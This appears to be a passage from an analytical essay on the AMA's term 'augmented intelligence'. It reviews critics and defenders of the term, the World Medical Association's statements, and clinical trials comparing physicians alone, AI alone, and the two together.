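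Published criticism of the AMA's term seems sparse. The mismatch between policy and billing codes, for instance, is an inference from the AMA's own documents, not a critic's complaint. The most direct criticism is Quinn's *Augmented AI and AMA Thinking* (2026), subtitled "Wishful Thinking?", in Discoveries in Health Policy. It relays the thesis of a paper by Cuocolo and Huisman in *European Radiology*. By Quinn's account, doctors and policymakers commonly adopt the position, or "the pose", that AI will augment physicians' work and not replace it. Quinn saw the same rhetoric in the AMA's speeches and press releases. He had ChatGPT collect examples, and remarked that it had replaced his work on the task rather than augmented it.

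It's a good joke, but looking up quotations is very different from diagnosing a patient. Quinn was less fair when he treated the "augmentative" category in Appendix S as part of the same rhetoric. The panel defines that category by the kind of output, such as a score, and has a separate category for software that reaches its own conclusions. The panel also created three levels of autonomy, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to hide the replacement of physicians behind a soft word.

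Eric Topol, a cardiologist, and Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, criticise the idea behind the word rather than the word itself. In an editorial covered in the Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they urged radiologists to rethink AI's assistive role and give people and software clearly separate jobs. IDx-DR already works that way. If Topol and Rajpurkar are right, a name that stresses assistance may lead hospitals to choose the wrong arrangement for some tasks, although that depends on how well physicians perform with AI assistance.

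The history of the phrase gives some support to the charge that "augmented" is a marketing term. *What's in a name?* (Romero-Brufau, Wyatt and colleagues, 2020) notes that Microsoft, like IBM, had stated a preference for "augmented", and suggests that such companies were perhaps responding to the public's fear of losing jobs to AI. The researchers' own employer, the Mayo Clinic, had officially settled on "augmented human intelligence", but they found that people there often used it interchangeably with "artificial intelligence".

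They then tested whether the softer name changed attitudes. They sent a six-question survey to clinical staff who were trying out two prediction programs at three clinics and a hospital in the American Midwest. Half of the staff, chosen at random, read questions about "artificial intelligence", and the rest read the same questions about "augmented human intelligence". Ninety-three people answered. On a five-point scale, the two groups' average answers differed by 0.04 to 0.22 points, which could easily be due to chance. About 7 percent of each group agreed that the technology would make their jobs obsolete.

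This result challenges both sides, because if the word doesn't change attitudes, it neither makes people complacent nor reassures them. However, the study was small and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more. The researchers thought a difference under one point would matter little in practice, but that threshold is high, since one point separates a neutral answer from agreement. The staff had also seen "artificial intelligence" in an earlier survey. The researchers didn't survey patients, who may know less about the software and be more influenced by its name.

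### What defenders of the term want from it

Defenders of the term, including the AMA's board in 2019, usually value it for the expectations it sets for people. For example, a designer who expects technology to extend human work might show a doctor the suspicious part of a scan instead of only a verdict. This seems plausible, but a hospital could get the same effect by requiring this feature in a contract, and could then check whether the designer had complied.

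*Replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Augmented Intelligence"* (Surapaneni, 2024), a letter to a journal of medical education, recommends the change to encourage more informed and responsible use of the technology. *A Costly Misdiagnosis* (Stefanacci, 2026) defends the term at greater length, mainly as it applies to medical publishing. Stefanacci argues that doctors and journals treat AI itself as the danger, so clinicians avoid useful tools and researchers hide their use of them. He reserves "augmented intelligence" for AI that an expert directs and validates while remaining accountable for the entire result.

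Stefanacci's definition is clearer than the AMA's because it depends on what a person does. It would exclude IDx-DR in an ordinary family practice, where nobody has the expertise to validate the reading. But the definition is still broad. In 2023 he published a letter that ChatGPT had written almost entirely from one prompt, and he changed a single word. He calls this augmented intelligence because he wrote the prompt, checked the text and took responsibility for it. A doctor could meet the same conditions while signing a program's diagnoses all day. Whether that protected the patients would depend on how carefully she checked the diagnoses, which nobody could tell from her signature.

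### The World Medical Association changes its title

In October 2019 the World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national physicians' organisations, adopted the AMA's term in a statement on "Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care". The WMA (2019) called "augmented intelligence" the more appropriate term in health care because such systems are meant to coexist with human decision-making. The AMA's board had given nearly the same reason, but the WMA left out the board's words "fully autonomous". A footnote limited "health care AI" to systems that "augment, not replace, the work of clinicians". Read strictly, the footnote excluded software that replaces some of that work from the statement's recommendations on transparency and oversight, though physicians would presumably want them most for such software.

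The WMA replaced that statement in October 2025 with one on "Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care". The WMA (2025) now defines the two terms separately. Artificial intelligence is the technology, and augmented intelligence is the use of it "designed to support—not replace—human capabilities". It also accepts that AI may work independently in specific, well-defined tasks, under human accountability.

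The WMA's new definitions reserve "AI" for artificial intelligence, removing an ambiguity that remains in the AMA's usage. In 2019 the WMA had introduced "AI" as artificial intelligence, then announced a paragraph later that it would stand for augmented intelligence from then on. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2022), a paper setting out the AMA's position, opens with "Augmented Intelligence (AI)" systems that harness "the promise of artificial intelligence". No study seems to have tested whether the shared abbreviation misleads readers, so this remains an inference. The Mayo Clinic had avoided the problem by using the term "augmented human intelligence", or AHI.

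The WMA also says openly that it keeps the word "augmented" because the term "reinforces the physician's role as the final decision-maker" and makes the profession's advocacy more effective with policymakers who would otherwise just say "AI". This is the best evidence for the suspicion that the word protects physicians' professional interests, although it comes from the WMA and not the AMA. Serving those interests doesn't make the position wrong. Patients also benefit when a doctor catches a program's mistake, although they are harmed if insisting on a doctor means that nobody examines their eyes.

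The 2025 statement is less clear on that choice than in its definitions. The WMA requires a licensed physician to review all AI outputs, and keep final authority over them, "before they shape clinical care". That seems to leave little room for the independent tasks it allows a few paragraphs earlier. A family doctor who glances at an IDx-DR result before the patient leaves might satisfy the rule, even if she couldn't judge the photographs. The WMA also holds that final responsibility for a diagnosis must always lie with the physician, whereas the AMA wants the makers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis. But the WMA also says developers should share legal liability, so the two bodies may be closer in practice than their principles suggest.

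At the 79th World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, the World Medical Association joined organisations of dentists, nurses, pharmacists and physiotherapists in a statement on digital health. They wrote that "artificial intelligence must support—not replace—the patient–health professional relationship". The AMA demands the same thing but uses the term "augmented intelligence".

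## Whether physicians working with AI do better than either alone

In 2018, Jesse Ehrenfeld claimed that AI and a clinician together can outperform "what either can do alone". The phrase came from a 2017 article by two doctors, Jonathan Chen and Steven Asch, which the American Medical Association's board had already quoted in Report 41. Chen and Asch were predicting what software would achieve with "the best" human clinician, and the board called this a promise that developers, hospitals and others still had to fulfil.

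To test the claim, researchers need results on the same cases for physicians alone, AI alone, and the two together. Many studies don't test the AI alone, so they can show that AI helps physicians but not that the two together do better than the AI would by itself.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", in which a team beats the human alone, from "synergy", in which it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. A team has to achieve only augmentation to fit the AMA's term. Ehrenfeld claimed that physicians and AI achieve synergy, which is much harder.

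"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported results for humans alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the teams beat the humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

The result depended heavily on whether the humans or the AI did better alone. When the humans outperformed the AI, the teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and when the AI outperformed the humans, the teams fell 0.54 below the AI. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks. People classifying photographs of birds got 81 percent right and the AI 73 percent, and together they got 90. People spotting fake hotel reviews got 55 percent right and the AI again 73, but together they got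 69. In nearly all the experiments a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software.

If this holds in medicine, the AMA's claim may be true of a task for some years, then become false once software outperforms doctors at it. But the experiments varied widely, and most were not about medicine. Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies, all from health care. They too found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians working with AI did better than either alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*.

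### Trials of diagnosis with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Chen, who had helped make the 2017 prediction, was one of the researchers. Half the physicians could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis.

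The physicians who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those who didn't had a median of 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The comparison somewhat favoured GPT-4. The researchers had refined their instructions to it over several rounds, whereas the physicians wrote their own, and more than half of them used chatbots less than once a month. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of diagnosing a real patient. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify AI diagnosis without physician oversight.

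Everett and colleagues' *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) describes an attempt to close the gap with a version of GPT-4 built for collaboration. In another trial, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). The trials used different cases and scoring, so the scores below are comparable only within each row. The figures for Everett's trial come from Bentegeac and colleagues' paper.

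| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on the workflow | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Better design clearly helped in Everett's trial. Still, the AI alone had the highest score in all three.

### How a team can beat the physician and still fall short of the AI

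For the kidney trial, Bentegeac and colleagues recruited 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France. Forty-four worked without AI. The other 53 first listed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their list. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was on the list.

The 53 clinicians gave roughly 270 answers, and 69 were right before they saw the AI's suggestion. Of the roughly 200 wrong answers, 178 were followed by a correct suggestion from GPT-5. The clinicians corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong. A wrong suggestion led someone to abandon a right answer only once. They finished with about 155 right answers, or 57.5 percent.

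If the clinicians had accepted all 178 correct suggestions and kept their own right answers, they would have gotten about 247 answers right. That is over 90 percent, well above GPT-5's score, so clinicians and GPT-5 together could have done better than either alone on these cases. The clinicians couldn't know in advance which suggestions were correct, but if they had accepted every suggestion, they would have scored about as well as GPT-5. They used their own judgment instead and scored 20 points lower.

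AI helped, but the 20-point difference between the two groups' final scores is a fairer measure of the gain than the 32-point rise within the AI group. Before seeing any suggestion, the clinicians in the AI group got only 25.4 percent right, against 37.2 percent for those who worked without AI, perhaps because they tried less hard knowing that help was coming. Even the 20-point difference may overstate the gain, because the clinicians without AI had no other references to consult, unlike those in Goh's trial.

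### Different mistakes, and who can spot them

A physician working with AI can do better than either alone if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them is right. The first condition often holds. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compares radiologists and software on the mammograms of 454 survivors who had developed cancer in the other breast. The radiologists found 243 of the cancers, including 38 that the software missed. The software found 271, including 66 that the radiologists missed. Together they could have caught 309, or 68 percent. However, a clinic that followed up everything either of them suspected would also have more false alarms, which this count can't measure because it covers only patients who had cancer.

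The second condition is harder to meet. Clinicians in the kidney trial resisted wrong advice well, but radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of 40 wrong, a much higher share than in real screening. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often it does in practice.

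Teams may do better at writing than at diagnosis. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health care professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. AI drafts that physicians had revised scored at least 4 in an estimated 85 percent of ratings, against 65 percent for physicians' own texts and 53 percent for unrevised AI drafts. This is the kind of advantage over either alone that Ehrenfeld described, but the study used hypothetical scenarios at a single hospital. The result also fits Vaccaro's data, in which teams' performance fell when they had to choose between fixed options and seemed to improve when they had to create something.

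### Results with real patients

The best evidence that AI helps doctors in real care comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every examination. In the AI group, software determined which examinations needed a second reader and helped the readers find suspicious areas.

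With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to Sánchez, and had 44 percent less reading to do. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results make a substantial increase with AI unlikely. The rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

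The trial can't test Ehrenfeld's claim because no group used AI alone. It also isn't a clear case of "augmentation", since the software assisted one radiologist but saved work by replacing the other.

In primary care in Kenya, clinicians made fewer errors with AI, but a later trial did not find that their patients did better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics, made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors with an AI assistant. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes the later randomised trial, at 16 Penda clinics, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not physicians. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others, ReachMD reported, which was not a significant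 difference. The clinicians did keep better records and plan treatment better with AI.

When failure is this rare, even a useful tool can show little benefit in two weeks. But the result is a good reason not to assume that fewer errors on paper will make patients healthier.

### Loss of skill

Most of these comparisons treat the physician's own ability as fixed, but using AI may change it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to flag growths during colonoscopy. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent of those after.

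The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" unaided detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Their caution was justified, because the patients or the season could also explain a change over so short a period. This was the only direct evidence of lost skill that Sánchez found. In an earlier randomised trial that he describes, similar software raised detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent while it was in use. The software may therefore improve doctors' detection while they use it but weaken their ability to detect without it.

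A main reason for having doctors check the software is to catch its mistakes, and doctors who get out of practice will be less able to do that. A hospital could respond by having them work without AI on some days, or it could decide that their checks no longer add much.

### The August 2026 exchange

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They cite the AMA's use of "augmented intelligence" as an example of the prevailing view, and disagree with it. They argue that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

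- gathering medical information from patients;
- working out which diagnoses are possible;
- choosing tests;
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines;
- managing chronic diseases.

Their second argument is that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They rely on Vaccaro's meta-analysis and on evidence that people, especially experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate.

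Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out much of their evidence. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 percent for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, restrictions that hospitals don't impose. One result came from real patients with diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care.

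Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of the evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the health care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA has the opposite interest, since it represents the physicians whom the software might replace.

The first argument is strong for written cases, where the trials by Goh, Everett and Bentegeac all support it. The second applies mainly when a physician reviews the AI's whole decision and then makes the final one. Of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, only three divided the work in advance, too few to settle whether this is better. The Swedish screening programme also divided the work, and it did well.

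Sumant Ranji, a physician, objected in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily mean better care. He pointed to the Kenyan trial, in which records improved but patients' results did not. His warning is fair, but the Kenyan clinicians were working with AI, so the trial is at least as much of a problem for people who favour pairing clinicians with AI.

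John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, gave a different answer. He told Axios that performing a diagnostic test does not by itself amount to practising medicine, which he called an art that AI tools augment, Owens reported. Whyte did not dispute the article's figures, but he understated its claim, which also covers treatment and chronic disease. He is right, though, that a program could do all five tasks well and still not do a physician's whole job. Whyte also argued that human judgment and intuition matter, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. If they make diagnoses more accurate, trials should be able to detect the difference.

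### The AMA's five enduring responsibilities

The AMA gave a fuller answer in a framework it released with the Digital Medicine Society the same month. In the American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), physicians have five responsibilities that will last while their daily tasks change:

1. **Preserve trust through human connection.** Physicians help patients interpret information, cope with uncertainty and take part in decisions.
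2. **Demonstrate and promote clinical judgment.** They weigh evidence and risks against each patient's circumstances and goals, and are accountable for the decision.
3. **Lead the evolution of medical practice.** They help decide which work should stay with physicians and which can go to other staff, patients or technology.
4. **Steward the responsible use of technology.** They evaluate AI tools and intervene when one fails a patient.
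5. **Advance the profession.** They train new physicians and preserve the independent expertise that oversight requires.

The AMA makes a large concession here by writing that the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". On this view, physicians could hand over much of diagnosis to AI and keep all five responsibilities. That would be hard under the AMA's 2024 policy, which calls for a physician who can step in wherever AI influences a clinical decision.

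But the AMA also expects the five responsibilities to hold however technology develops, because patients will keep relying on physicians for judgment and accountability "that technology alone cannot" provide. The framework offers no evidence for its prediction about judgment. Trials of diagnosis test some of what the AMA means by judgment, and so far the results don't favour physicians.

### Which arguments for oversight the experiments can test

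One argument for physician oversight is that it catches mistakes. Experiments can test this, and their results count against giving physicians the final say on every task. They support oversight for tasks that doctors still do better than software. For other tasks, a hospital would need to show that its own physicians improve on the program's results, which it could do by comparing their decisions with the program's in cases where they overruled it.

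Accountability is a separate argument. Someone should have to answer for harm to a patient, and a licensing board can discipline a doctor but not a program. Diagnostic scores can't determine who should be responsible. The law could hold the maker responsible, as the AMA wants for autonomous systems. Experiments can, however, help determine whether it is fair to blame the physician. Sánchez notes that a doctor might be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one. If doctors have no good way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, making them liable gives patients someone to sue but little protection.

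The argument from trust is partly testable. In an op-ed on Utah's prescribing pilot, which Henry quotes, Whyte wrote that patients must trust AI to be "safe, effective and subject to meaningful oversight". Researchers can measure safety and effectiveness and ask patients whom they trust. But patients may trust a physician's approval more than it deserves.

Experiments are least informative about patients' values. A frail patient with failing kidneys may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one on dialysis, and researchers can't score that choice as right or wrong. A program could ask about such preferences too, and researchers could study whether patients then get the care they want. Some patients will still want a person to talk to them about dying, even if a program would explain it more accurately. Their preference is a good reason to make sure they can see a physician, but not to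 deny software to patients who would rather use it.
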